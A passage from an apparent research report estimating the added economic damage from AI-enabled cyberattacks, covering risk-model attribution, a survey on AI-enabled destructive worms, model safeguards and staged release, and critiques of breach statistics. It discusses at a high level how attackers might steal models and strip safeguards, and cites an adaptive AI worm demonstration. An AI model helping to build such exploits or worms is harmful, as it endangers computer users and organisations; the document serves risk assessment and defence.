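To find out which factors cause an increase, the team used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The method goes through every order in which the factors could change, measures how much each factor adds when it changes, and averages that amount across the orders.

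In dollars, what a factor adds depends on the order. In the first section's example, AI multiplies the number of attackers by 1.3. If this happens first, the yearly loss rises from $10 million to $13 million. If it happens last, the loss rises from $19.8 million to $25.7 million, so the same change adds almost twice as much. Logarithms remove this difference because they turn multiplication into addition, and a factor of 1.3 adds the same amount to the logarithm of the loss in any order. When all four factors rise, the calculation reduces to

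share of a factor = log(ratio for that factor) / sum of the logs of all four ratios

| Factor | Ratio with AI | Natural log | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1.3 | 0.262 | 28% |
| Attempts per attacker | 1.2 | 0.182 | 19% |
| Chance of success | 1.5 | 0.405 | 43% |
| Damage per success | 1.1 | 0.095 | 10% |

These shares of the $15.7 million in added damage come to about $4.4 million, $3.0 million, $6.7 million and $1.6 million. They include the $4.7 million that arises only because the increases happen together. This division is a reasonable convention, but preventing only the rise in the success rate would save about $8.6 million, more than its $6.7 million share.

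When a factor falls, the team gives it a negative share and scales the shares so that their absolute values sum to 100%. A factor can therefore have a large share even when the total changes very little.

The main cause of the increase varied across the nine scenarios. It was never the number of attempts per attacker, partly because the simulated experts expected criminals to worry about getting caught.

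### One model's contribution

All of these results use the baseline without AI, so they estimate what AI as a whole adds at a given level of ability, not what any one model adds. They also assume that every attacker in the scenario uses the AI fully and that no safeguard limits that use.

To estimate the effect of one release, an analyst could run the risk model at the ability of the best existing AI and again at that of the new one, then subtract. But the ability levels are coarse. Murray and colleagues used BountyBench tasks as levels, and their ranking has no level between the 16th task and the 31st. A new model that improved from the 16th task to the 30th would therefore appear to add no damage.

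The test scores in the study are also out of date. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench tasks in May 2024, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 was solving 55% of the 37 tasks that Anthropic ran. On the detection tasks in BountyBench, the best score Murray and colleagues had was Codex's 12.5%. Models have improved a lot since then, and GPT-6.2 Astra can break into simulated networks that have real security controls. The saturated level, which was hypothetical in 2025, is probably now the better guide to what attackers could do with full access to the best models. It is also the top of the scale, so once a model can complete the hardest task in both benchmarks, the estimated loss can't rise even if later models are more capable.

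### Berkeley's network

Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose a more flexible use of the same mathematics. They object that company limits on AI abilities work as strict cut-offs, so a model counts as risky above the line and safe below it. They would replace the cut-offs with estimated probabilities from a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each link shows how one quantity affects the probability of another.

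The advantage of such a network is that new evidence can change the estimate. Suppose researchers think there is a 30% chance that a model can run a whole phishing campaign by itself. They expect yearly losses of $50 million if it can and $10 million if it can't, so the expected loss is $22 million. The model then passes a test that a capable model would pass 80% of the time and a less capable one 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it can run a campaign rises to

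(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%

and the expected loss rises to about $35 million. A later report of a real campaign could change it again.

Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network, but a simpler one. They calculate forward from a test result to the loss. They can't use the network to answer other questions, such as how success at one stage should change the estimate for another, because it doesn't contain enough information. Jackson and colleagues regard the study as a useful demonstration and want researchers to try other designs.

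The Berkeley paper uses phishing as its example. It breaks AI's effect into parts that researchers could measure, including how realistic the messages are, how well attackers choose and research their targets, how much of the work AI automates and how many messages attackers send. It also considers AI tools that defenders use against phishing, whereas Murray and colleagues assume that defences stay the same. The Berkeley paper shows how to build a risk estimate but doesn't propose a specific limit, so it can't yet be used to decide whether a particular model is too dangerous.

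A richer network also needs many more estimates. If an outcome depends on five yes-or-no conditions, someone has to supply a probability for each of the 32 combinations. If each condition had four levels instead of two, there would be 1,024. To avoid the same problem, Murray and colleagues linked each risk factor to only one benchmark, because using several would have multiplied the number of questions for the experts.

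### Asking experts for the total

A simpler method would be to describe a new model to experts in full and ask how much yearly damage they expect it to cause. They could then use everything known about the model, not just its scores on two benchmarks, and allow for how the factors affect one another. In the ransomware scenario, each group earns about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. If AI raised a group's success rate by half, the group would earn about $3.2 million from the same number of attempts, which might attract new groups. Heavy losses might also lead companies to improve their defences. A risk model that treats the factors as independent captures these effects only if the experts happen to include them in their separate answers.

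SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier to answer. Experts given a broad question may each imagine a different kind of attack, so their answers can differ even if they agree about the risk. A single total also wouldn't show which factor was responsible or where extra defences would help most. But the researchers accept that combining the answers could lose the benefit of narrow questions, and they haven't yet compared the two methods.

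Agreement on narrow questions can also give false confidence. Experts may agree on every factor but disagree about the total because they disagree about how the factors combine, and the risk model's range doesn't include that uncertainty. Asking the same experts to estimate both the factors and the total would reveal this disagreement. SaferAI's researchers hope to do this and use the estimates of the total to correct the detailed model.

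Neither method can replace a comparison with real losses, which the team has not yet made. In their paper on the method, Murray and colleagues suggest that researchers should review a risk model if it predicts a tenfold rise and actual losses show no effect. This comparison would be hard to make with global totals, because the extra $920 million a year from a tenfold rise in the ransomware scenario would not show up in them. A useful check would need to count successful ransomware attacks on firms of this size separately, before and after criminals began to use AI.

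## How much damage could AI-enabled worms add?

Halstead and Righetti have already asked the same respondents about both the total loss and its parts for one severe scenario, a destructive computer worm. Their 2026 GovAI study, which also provided the earlier cost figures for WannaCry and NotPetya, estimates how much more damage such worms would do if AI removed the hardest step in making one. It gives both a yearly average and the chance of a single incident causing at least $10 billion in damage.

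The study covers only worms, or self-spreading programs, that wipe, lock or corrupt data on many computers, not those that steal secrets or damage machinery. It also counts only economic losses, so its totals exclude harm to hospital patients and effects on a war.

### The hardest step

The researchers focus on what they call an elite exploit. It works without any action by the victim, lets the attacker run programs on a remote computer, gives at least administrator control of that computer, and works against software on more than 10 million systems. A worm with such an exploit can spread quickly and do lasting damage.

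The history of worms suggests that most attackers lack these exploits. Of 17 major worms between 1998 and 2023, 13 appeared before 2005, and lone hackers probably launched at least eight of those. Then software companies improved their security, and major worms became rare. The only two after 2008 were WannaCry and NotPetya, and both appeared within 11 weeks of a public leak of exploits from the US National Security Agency.

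Halstead and Righetti estimate that an elite exploit costs $100,000 to $1 million to develop, while software that locks or wipes files sells for about $1,000. In a preliminary count made with the help of an AI model, they found nine elite exploits that attackers had used since 2020. States or commercial spyware companies were behind all nine.

The rest of the work is also hard. After the leak, anyone could download the exploits for free, but no lone hacker is known to have released a comparably damaging worm before most users had patched their systems. Even WannaCry, which North Korean state hackers wrote, contained many errors. If AI helped only with exploits, many attackers might still fail. The researchers think AI's help is unlikely to be that limited, because a model that can write elite exploits would probably be good at the other programming too.

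### What the respondents had to imagine

The survey's respondents were cybersecurity experts, whom the researchers chose because they were easy to reach, and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Eight experts and 13 forecasters answered the first wave, in July and August 2025. Four experts and 13 forecasters answered the second, in December 2025 and January 2026.

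Respondents compared two scenarios. In the baseline, AI makes no further progress. In the other, a study at the end of 2025 finds that the best AI models enable 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work. Respondents also had to assume that these models have no safeguards and are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and modify them.

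"Moderately skilled" means OC2 on RAND's scale, which is one broadly capable person with up to $10,000 to spend on an operation. Respondents estimated that there are 10,000 to 100,000 such hackers in the world. The condition therefore implies that 2,500 to 25,000 of them could make an elite exploit, while the researchers estimate that almost none can today.

The baseline already includes the AI of 2025, so the difference between the two worlds is the damage added by further AI progress. A single company's release may account for only part of that damage.

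The answers are less reliable than those in an ordinary forecasting contest. The condition was hypothetical, so nobody could score most of the forecasts. Unlike the experts in Murray and colleagues' study, respondents could not discuss and revise their answers. Some of the experts had also commented on drafts of the report. Questions that depend on an imagined level of AI are still a practical way to estimate added damage, and other surveys use them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 that covered cybercrime losses among other harms and tied many of its questions to specific scenarios of AI progress.

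### Capability, willingness and damage

The risk model has three parts. For each of the five levels of attacker, respondents estimated the chance that an attacker at that level could make a destructive worm within a year, and the chance that at least one would be willing to release it. Multiplying the two gives the yearly chance of an attack from that level, p. The results combine as follows:

chance of an attack = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

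expected damage = chance of an attack × damage from one attack

This estimate covers only the first major worm of the year. It does not model how that attack might lead companies to improve their security or inspire imitators.

These are the baseline medians from the second wave. Each cell gives the researchers' own estimate, then the experts', then the forecasters'.

| Attacker | Can make an elite exploit | Can do the rest | At least one is willing |
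|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: hobbyist | 0% / 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% / 1% | 99% / 90% / 99% |
| OC2: lone professional | 0.1% / 0% / 0.5% | 8% / 0% / 7% | 85% / 85% / 99% |
| OC3: criminal group | 6% / 1% / 25% | 33% / 5% / 50% | 4% / 60% / 90% |
| OC4: mid-level state | 33% / 27% / 70% | 100% / 55% / 95% | 4% / 57% / 18% |
| OC5: leading state | 95% / 94% / 95% | 100% / 98% / 99% | 3% / 35% / 5% |

The researchers' medians imply a yearly chance of attack of about 2.9% from leading states (95% × 100% × 3%), 1.3% from mid-level states and less than 0.1% from everyone else, or about 4.2% combined. The same calculation gives 38% with the experts' medians and 26% with the forecasters'. There have been two such worms since 2009, which suggests a rate of about 13% a year, so the researchers' figure looks low and the other two look high. Multiplying medians is only a rough check because the study's own simulations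 draw from the full range of answers.

The table below uses the same arithmetic to show how the condition could raise the damage. It starts from the researchers' medians and an assumed $40 billion in damage per worm, roughly the middle of a range they consider plausible. The changes in each row are illustrative.

| What AI changes | Yearly chance of an attack | Added damage per year |
|---|---|---|
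| Nothing | 4.2% | None |
| 25% of lone professionals can make elite exploits | 5.8% | $0.6 billion |
| All criminal groups and mid-level states can too | 9.5% | $2.1 billion |
| AI also does the rest of the work for all these attackers | 29.5% | $10 billion |

If AI only helps lone hackers with exploits, the effect is modest, because the researchers estimate that only 8% of them could finish the worm. The largest increase in damage comes from AI that also enables them to finish it. The overall estimate therefore depends heavily on whether AI that can write exploits can also do the rest of the work.

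In the published simulations, AI-enabled worms add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion in damage a year. In each group's results, the top of the 90% interval for expected damage is ten to a hundred times the bottom.

The model's structure may also make the result too low. It treats every attacker at a given level as equally capable, so a 25% chance for lone professionals is effectively a 25% chance that all of them can make an exploit. But the condition is that a quarter of them can. If 8% of that quarter could finish the worm, 2% of all lone professionals could launch one. The researchers put the chance that nobody at this level is willing at 15%. If willingness is unrelated to skill, the chance that nobody among the capable 2% is willing is 0.15 to the power 0.02, or about 96.3%, which leaves a 3.7% chance of an attack. That is more than double the model's 1.7%. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge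 that a separate figure for the number of attackers might have been better.

### How bad a worm could be

The survey didn't ask what one worm would cost, so the researchers estimated the damage themselves. They argue that the attacks of 2017 could easily have been much worse. WannaCry contained a kill switch, which a security researcher found and triggered after about seven hours. Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine. Microsoft had also released patches for the flaws both worms exploited before the attacks.

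| Basis of the worst-case estimate | Damage |
|---|---|
| WannaCry spreads for another 2 to 13 hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion |
| NotPetya costs the world the same share of output as a minister claimed for Ukraine | $408 billion |
| A worm destroys 5% of the world's computers, as an official claimed for Ukraine | $25 billion |
| Scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's | $85 billion to $193 billion |

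The WannaCry estimate starts from 230,000 infected computers and $2 billion in damage, and assumes that both double every 1.2 hours and that no computer is patched. After eight more hours the damage is $210 billion, and after 13 the worm has reached all 400 million or so vulnerable machines. The researchers rightly consider the upper end far too high. Defenders would disconnect their systems, and the worm would slow as it ran out of new targets. Damage also doesn't rise in proportion to infections, because a company that has to close when it loses 10% of its computers loses much less when the other 90% are infected.

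The $25 billion estimate for replacing computers should be $50 billion given its assumptions, which include 2 billion computers worldwide and a cost of $500 for each one destroyed. Both figures omit lost business, so the true cost of such an attack would be higher.

Lloyd's more detailed scenarios involve roughly 30 million to 73 million infected computers, at a cost of about $2,600 to $2,800 per computer, compared with about $17,000 for NotPetya. The researchers concluded from these scenarios that a worst-case worm in 2017 would have cost on the order of $100 billion. Security has improved since then, so they use $150 billion as a rough upper limit today.

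The lower limit is less clear, because the chapter on damage sets it at $10 billion but the chapter on results uses $1 billion. The geometric midpoint of the range is about $39 billion with a lower limit of $10 billion, and about $12 billion with a lower limit of $1 billion. Using the smaller limit could therefore cut the estimated damage from a typical worm by more than two thirds.

### Asking for the total

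In the first wave, respondents also estimated the overall risk directly. The median expert put the chance of at least one worm costing $10 billion or more in 2026 at about 12% in the baseline and 41% under the condition. The median forecaster's estimate also roughly tripled, from about 5% to 15%.

These answers imply a minimum for the added damage. Raising the probability of an event that costs at least $10 billion by 29 percentage points adds at least $2.9 billion a year in expected damage, and the forecasters' 10-point increase adds at least $1 billion. Both figures are within the risk model's range of $1 billion to $10 billion. The agreement is reassuring, but the estimates are not fully independent, since many of the same people answered both sets of questions after reading the same background paper.

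The researchers also converted the baseline probabilities into expected damage from the first major worm of the year. The experts' probabilities gave $2.4 billion (90% interval: $470 million to $12 billion), and the forecasters' gave $990 million ($110 million to $7.8 billion). The historical average since 2009 is on the order of $1 billion a year.

Another question asked about the damage from all destructive worms in a year, and it produced much larger numbers:

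| Group | Baseline | With the condition | Added damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | $15 billion | $67 billion | $52 billion |
| Median forecaster | $10 billion | $33 billion | $23 billion |

These baselines are about ten times the historical average, which Halstead and Righetti find implausible. Smaller worms can't explain the gap if a few large attacks cause most of the damage.

How the survey calculated its totals probably explains part of it. Respondents gave a probability for each range of damage, and the survey multiplied each probability by a damage figure for that range. The median forecaster put a 35% chance on damage of $100 million to $1 billion, which adds about $190 million to the expected total if the midpoint of the range is used. The same forecaster put a 0.1% chance on damage of $1 trillion to $10 trillion, which adds about $5.5 billion, nearly 30 times as much. It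 is very hard to judge whether the chance of such an event is one in a thousand or one in ten thousand. Even the bottom of that range is several times the researchers' worst case.

Respondents settled on these figures after having the chance to correct their totals. The increase of two to five times is more credible than the dollar amounts, because an error that inflates the estimates with and without AI by the same factor doesn't change the ratio between them. Tripling the historical average of about $1 billion a year would add about $2 billion a year.

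### Who would release a worm

Almost all the experts agreed that some lone hackers would release a destructive worm but can't make one, and that leading states can make one. They disagreed about whether states would release one, and about what criminal groups and mid-level states can do. Some experts gave mid-level states a 1% to 5% chance of being able to make an elite exploit, while several others gave them more than 50%.

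The researchers' low estimates of willingness are based mainly on past behaviour. Criminal groups have reason to avoid attention. The Ukrainian group behind the Conficker worm infected about 10 million computers starting in 2008 but never used them for a major attack, because the worm had become too notorious. WannaCry's payment addresses received only about $250,000, whereas North Korea stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in a targeted attack. NotPetya hit Russian companies as well as others, which gives Russia a reason not to repeat the attack.

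However, North Korea has few systems of its own connected to the internet, so it has less to fear from a worm that spreads out of control. A war could also change what a state is willing to do.

Even so, the experts' estimate of 35% for leading states seems too high. It implies that a leading state would release a destructive worm about every three years, while Halstead and Righetti count one such attack in 26 years. The 35% is also the median of only four experts' answers, so it is the midpoint between two people's answers.

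This disagreement matters less for added damage than for the baseline. Leading states can almost certainly make elite exploits already, so AI would hardly change the risk from them, however willing they are to use them. The experts' and forecasters' estimates for criminal groups and mid-level states matter much more for added damage, because many of those attackers may be willing to launch such attacks but not yet able to.

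### Safeguards and a head start for defenders

The results so far are for a scenario in which anyone can download the models and use them without restriction. Respondents also considered two stricter policies. Under one, AI companies keep the models on their own servers, train them to refuse harmful requests, and try to stop users from getting round the refusals. Under the other, four large software companies and three vetted security organisations get an unrestricted version for four months, while the public gets one with safeguards. After that, the AI companies release the unrestricted model to everyone.

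The median expert and the median forecaster both expected each policy to make a worm costing at least $10 billion less likely than it would be under immediate open release. But answers varied widely, and some respondents expected very little effect. Respondents generally thought safeguards would stop mainly less skilled attackers. Many also worried that a sophisticated group could steal a model, remove its safeguards and sell elite exploits to others, so that safeguards would no longer stop even unskilled attackers.

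Several respondents doubted that four months would be long enough for defenders. The researchers estimate that it takes two weeks to three months after a repair is released for 90% of users of common software to install it. If it takes three months, defenders would have only about a month to find the flaws and write the repairs. Some respondents added that releasing the model after the four months would undo much of the benefit, since attackers could then keep using it to look for new flaws.

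The estimate of $1 billion to $10 billion in added damage is therefore probably too high for a model that a company keeps on its own servers with strong safeguards. It fits an equally capable open-weight model much better.

### Has AI reached the condition?

In the first wave, the median expert expected AI to reach the condition in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029, according to the report's summary. Its main text gives 2032 and 2030. Halstead and Righetti now consider the forecasts conservative because of what happened in early 2026.

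When respondents answered, AI models were already good at finding flaws but poor at turning them into exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos Preview did so 181 times on the same flaws. Mythos Preview also produced an exploit with three of the four elite features, lacking reach because the operating system it worked on had too few users.

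The researchers did not think AI had met the condition by mid-2026. No unrestricted version of Mythos was public. Its best results also came from expert teams with large computing budgets, whereas the condition is about moderately skilled people working alone. But the researchers couldn't rule out that an open-weight model with Mythos's capabilities and no safeguards would meet it. Newer models can break into better-defended simulated networks than Mythos Preview could in April, so capability now seems a smaller obstacle than access to a model without safeguards.

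A worm may not need an elite exploit. The study leaves out worms that combine many weaker exploits, worms that need some action by the victim, and worms that use AI to change their behaviour as they spread. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, demonstrated a worm of the third kind on a test network of servers, office computers and smart devices. According to Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, they used open-weight models in a laboratory isolated from the internet.

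The demonstration doesn't show how far such a worm would spread against real defences or what it would cost. But open-weight models were enough to run it, so worms of this type could start to add damage before any model meets the condition in the GovAI survey. The survey's estimates would not include that damage.

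## Can AI's effect be seen in records of real attacks?

Surveys and risk models forecast what attackers might do with AI. But criminals already use it, so records of real attacks might show how much damage it adds. One widely quoted figure seems to measure this. IBM (2026) reports that one in four malicious data breaches in its latest annual study was AI-enabled, and that the AI-enabled breaches cost $6 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. In *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), IBM attributes the difference to AI, describing AI-driven attacks as "adding an average of USD 1 million per breach".

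The figures compare two groups of breaches, not the same attacks with and without AI. The groups may differ in many ways besides AI, so the figures don't support that description.

### How IBM gets its figures

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carries out the study for IBM. The 2026 edition covers breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026. The organisations span 16 countries and 17 industries, and the data come from interviews, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

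A breached company can usually say what the attackers took, but it may have to guess whether they used AI. IBM says that most of the AI-enabled attacks involved deepfake impersonation or AI-enabled malware. A faked video call is fairly easy to recognise afterwards, but malware written with AI can look like any other, and using a chatbot only to choose victims leaves no trace at the victim's company. The true share could therefore be well above one in four, or below it if some companies blamed AI for attacks that were merely skilful.

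Ponemon uses activity-based costing, according to *Cost-of-Breach Disclosure* (2026), a website that describes the previous edition. Researchers estimate the cost of each activity that a breach made necessary and add up the results. Two categories, lost business and "detection and escalation", made up 63% of costs in the 2026 study, or about $3.1 million of the average breach. The estimate of lost business is partly a judgement, because nobody can observe the sales a company would have made without the breach.

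The number of AI-enabled breaches is also small: about 150 (a quarter of 602), or fewer if some of the breaches were accidents. If the costs of 150 breaches had a standard deviation of $6 million, as large as their average, the 95% margin of error on that average would be about $1 million either way, and chance alone could produce much of the gap.

### Why the $1 million gap isn't added damage

Attackers who use AI may choose richer victims. In an invented example, a breach costs a large company $8 million and a small one $4 million, whether or not the attacker uses AI. There are 400 breaches in a year:

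| | AI-enabled breaches | Other breaches | All breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large victims ($8 million each) | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Small victims ($4 million each) | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| Average cost | $6 million | $4.67 million | $5 million |

These averages almost match IBM's, even though AI doesn't change the cost of a breach at either kind of company. The whole gap comes from the mix of victims. IBM's results suggest that the mix also differs in practice. Critical infrastructure sectors suffered 62% of the AI-driven attacks, with the highest concentrations in finance and energy. The average breach cost $6.3 million in finance and $5.2 million in energy, both above the overall average.

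Investigators may also be more likely to find AI in expensive breaches. Suppose attackers used AI in half of the breaches at large companies and half of those at small ones. Investigators find evidence of it in 60% of the AI-enabled cases at large companies, which can afford a thorough inquiry, but in only 20% of those at small companies. They would identify 30 of the 50 large cases and 30 of the 150 small ones, with an average cost of $6 million. The gap would appear again, although AI use was unrelated to the victim's size. IBM's way of calculating cost could strengthen this bias, because a longer investigation raises both the recorded cost of a breach and the chance of finding AI.

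The gap is also too small because the $4.99 million average includes the AI-enabled breaches themselves. If every breach in the study was malicious, the other three quarters cost about $4.65 million on average, and the gap would be $1.35 million. If some were accidents, a fair comparison would exclude those too. Press coverage has also confused the two averages. ASIS International's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) gives $6 million, the average for AI-enabled breaches, as the new average for all breaches.

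Comparing AI-enabled breaches with others at companies of the same size and in the same industry would reduce the gap in the example to zero. That would be correct if the attackers would have hit the same companies without AI. But AI may be the reason they could break into large companies, which is target uplift. Suppose that without AI they would have chosen large victims in one case out of six, as other attackers do. Then AI moved about 33 of the 100 attacks from small victims to large ones and added about $133 million in damage, all of which the adjustment for size would miss. The same table is therefore consistent both with no added damage and with $1.33 million per AI-enabled breach.

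An average cost per breach also doesn't measure how many breaches occur. If AI let criminals carry out 200 extra attacks on very small firms, at $1 million each, total losses would rise by $200 million. But the average AI-enabled breach would cost $2.67 million, less than the $4.67 million for other breaches. If we interpreted that gap the way IBM interprets its own, we would conclude that AI makes attacks cheaper for victims.

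IBM's figures put a rough limit on how much of the recent rise in breach costs AI could explain. The average cost of a breach rose 12% in a year, or by about $530,000. Even if AI added $1 million to every AI-enabled breach in 2026 and nothing in the year before, it would account for at most $250,000 of that rise, less than half.

### Where the 84% came from

In October 2026, CBS News published a much larger number in the headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026), but the article refers to 84% of surveyed victims. The number comes from the *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026), an annual survey by the security company Semperis. The report's own wording is that 84% of attacks "weaponized AI in some way".

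That definition is very broad. In the same survey, 40% of respondents said they were victims of an AI-based ransomware attack, and 44% said attackers had exploited their company's AI agents or systems. Semperis may have added these percentages to get its 84% figure, though that would only be correct if nobody reported both. A company's AI assistant can give attackers a new way in, but they may not have used AI to exploit it. The 40% figure is therefore more relevant for estimating what a model adds to an attacker's abilities.

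*Ransomware pressure now reaches employees' homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the survey's 1,200 respondents were IT and security professionals at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack. Because the survey includes no organisations that escaped, it can't show whether AI makes an attack more likely. Of the organisations surveyed, 69% had suffered more than one successful attack in the previous year, so the share of victims that faced AI-assisted attacks can differ from the share of attacks that used AI. If every victim had three attacks, and each attack independently had a 46% chance of involving AI, about 84% of victims would have faced at least one AI-assisted attack.

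Another survey's question was closer to added damage. Two thirds of ransomware victims said that AI made the attack more effective (Palmer, 2026, *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*). But victims have no way of knowing how the attack would have gone without AI.

### The 80% claim that MIT withdrew

The 84% figure resembles one from a year earlier. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security, attributed 80.83% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024 to criminals using AI. The school withdrew the paper after experts criticized it. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* names the security researchers Kevin Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins among the critics, and Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* says that specialists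 couldn't tell how the team had determined that AI was involved.

The paper counts 2,272 of its 2,811 attacks, or 81%, as linked to AI. That is exactly the number carried out by the eight criminal groups it lists as AI-enabled, from LockBit with 815 to FunkSec with 74. The share is high largely because the team labelled whole groups rather than individual attacks. If a group had used AI once to polish an email, every attack it carried out in two years would count as linked to AI. The share also depends heavily on individual labels, and without LockBit it would fall to 52%.

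The text also cites WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered attacks, although neither worm used AI. It gives 155 attacks for one group and 189 for another in one passage, but swaps the numbers in a table.

The two claims appear to be unrelated. Siegel and colleagues classified recorded incidents by the group responsible, while Semperis asked victims about a later period. The similar percentages are probably a coincidence, and neither supports the other. Both also have the weakness of treating all AI involvement as equally important. Even an accurate share of attacks that involve AI gives only an upper limit on the share that AI caused.

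### Counts of attacks and claims

If AI lets criminals attack more often, the number of attacks should rise. *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike found AI-enabled attacks nearly doubled in a year. But this count can double even if the total number of attacks stays the same. For example, criminals might carry out 1,000 attacks in each of two years, using AI in 200 of them the first year and 400 the second.

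The total would be a better guide, but the security companies that count ransomware don't agree even on its direction in 2025:

| Who counted | What they counted | Change in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| KELA | Recorded victims | Up 45%, to 7,549 |
| Malwarebytes | Attacks | Up 8% |
| Kaspersky | Share of organisations affected | Down in every region |

Digital IT News reports the KELA figure in *KELA Report Shows Surge in Cybercrime Driven by AI Threats*, TechCentral.ie reports the Malwarebytes figure in *Autonomous attacks ushered cybercrime into AI era in 2025* (2026), and Apostol reports the Kaspersky figure in *Kaspersky 2026 Ransomware Report Details Shifting Threats*. The companies have different customers and sources, so all three could be right about what they counted. But an AI effect of 10% or 20% would be smaller than the differences between their figures. Malwarebytes also found that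 intrusions run by people at a keyboard still dominated in 2025.

How attackers get in might reveal more than the total. If AI mainly helped attackers find and use software flaws, more attacks should begin that way. *State of Ransomware 2026* (Sophos, 2026), another survey of victims, reports that the share of attacks that began with an exploited flaw fell by 14 percentage points to 18%, while malicious emails and phishing together accounted for half. This is weak evidence against a large effect through software flaws before 2026. AI could still have had a large effect overall, because it also writes persuasive emails, and the number of attacks that exploit flaws can rise even as their share falls.

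As with the surveys, the main weakness of complaints to the FBI is that victims fooled by a convincing message often can't tell whether AI wrote it, even though they can usually state how much they lost. Any total for AI-related complaints will therefore miss cases where the AI worked well enough to go unnoticed and include cases where it made no difference to the outcome.

Insurers are better placed to calculate an attack rate because they know how many companies they cover, how large each one is and how many make a claim. The insurer Coalition warned in November 2026 that AI attacks could raise claims and premiums as financial fraud and business email compromise become more frequent (Underhill, 2026, in *Coalition*). In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. The warning is plausible because this crime depends on believable writing,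 but it is a forecast, not a measurement of what AI has already added to claims.

News reports often rely on individual incidents. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) supports its claim with expert comments and several recent cases. The cases show that AI-run attacks happen, but not how fast they are increasing, because there are only a handful of them and journalists look harder for such attacks once the subject is in the news.

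### What an AI company can see

An AI company can find out whether criminals used its model by reading their requests, without asking victims. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched 13,873 observed actions to the attack methods in MITRE ATT&CK. Verizon included part of the analysis in its 2026 report on data breaches.

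Most of the activity took place early in an attack. Only 54 of the 832 account holders used the model to spread through a network after breaking in, though those 54 had the highest risk scores on average. A person's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score. Guru and colleagues infer that the people who get the most help from AI aren't necessarily the most skilled.

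The most striking result is that the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. If the accounts split evenly between the two halves, chance would explain a difference of only about 7 points. Selection is a more serious problem, because the 832 accounts are only some of those Anthropic banned, which are only some of those criminals used. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify, and they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. If Anthropic became about two and a half times as good at catching and documenting serious cases, relative to minor ones, the share would rise from 33% to 56% even if criminals' behavior hadn't changed.

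The risk score also can't be converted into dollars. It runs from 0 to 100 and adds up three components: the threat the person poses, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. Guru and colleagues chose to add the components so that someone who builds working malware scores high even if no victim is known. The loss equation instead multiplies its factors, so an attack with no chance of success has an expected loss of zero. The score is sensible for deciding which accounts to investigate, but 100 high-scoring accounts might have caused $1 billion in losses or none.

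IBM therefore has data on losses but poor evidence of AI use, while Anthropic, which has good evidence of AI use, has no data on losses. It would help a great deal if an AI company could identify the victims in its own misuse cases and an insurer supplied their losses. Researchers would then know how much was lost in attacks where criminals definitely used a given model, though they would still have to estimate how much would have been lost without it.

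### Why the totals can't settle it

Another approach is to look for a rise in total losses, without identifying which attacks used AI. GovAI argues that this won't work for gradual increases. If AI raised losses by 20%, it would add about $100 billion a year to GovAI's $500 billion estimate, enough to reach the damage limits in some companies' policies. But the new total of $600 billion would still be well inside the estimate's 90% interval.

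The width of that interval slightly overstates the difficulty, because some errors are the same every year and cancel when researchers compare one year with the next. If true losses rose from $500 billion to $600 billion, a method that always captures half of them would show a rise from $250 billion to $300 billion, which is also 20%. GovAI's other objections are harder to answer. Most crime goes unreported, definitions of cybercrime keep changing, and sources measure it inconsistently, so the errors don't stay the same.

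Even a perfectly consistent survey would have sampling error. In the UK business survey behind part of GovAI's estimate, about 7% of firms suffered real harm from an attack. If AI raised that share by a fifth, comparing two yearly surveys of 2,180 firms each would show a statistically significant change only about 40% of the time.

Other changes can also hide AI's effect. In Semperis's surveys, the share of victims who paid a ransom fell from 78% in 2024 to 59% in 2026. Suppose AI raised the number of successful attacks by 20% over the same period and the average ransom didn't change. Total ransom payments would still fall by about 9%, compared with 24% without AI, so someone who looked only at the total might miss the harm AI had done.

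GovAI suggests watching for other signs, such as AI-generated code in malware samples, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in the labour market for fraud. The labour market is the most closely related to losses. If scam centres hire fewer people but reach as many victims, each worker has become more productive, and the centres could use the savings to expand. The other two signs mostly indicate how widely criminals have adopted AI, and adoption can rise long before losses do.

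### Comparisons that could isolate the effect

A difference-in-differences design, like the one Crosignani and colleagues used for NotPetya, could do better. Researchers would treat the release of an AI model as the event. They would choose a crime that the model makes easier, such as fraud by email, and a comparison crime that it hardly affects, then see whether the two diverge after the release:

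effect = (affected crime after ÷ before) ÷ (comparison crime after ÷ before)

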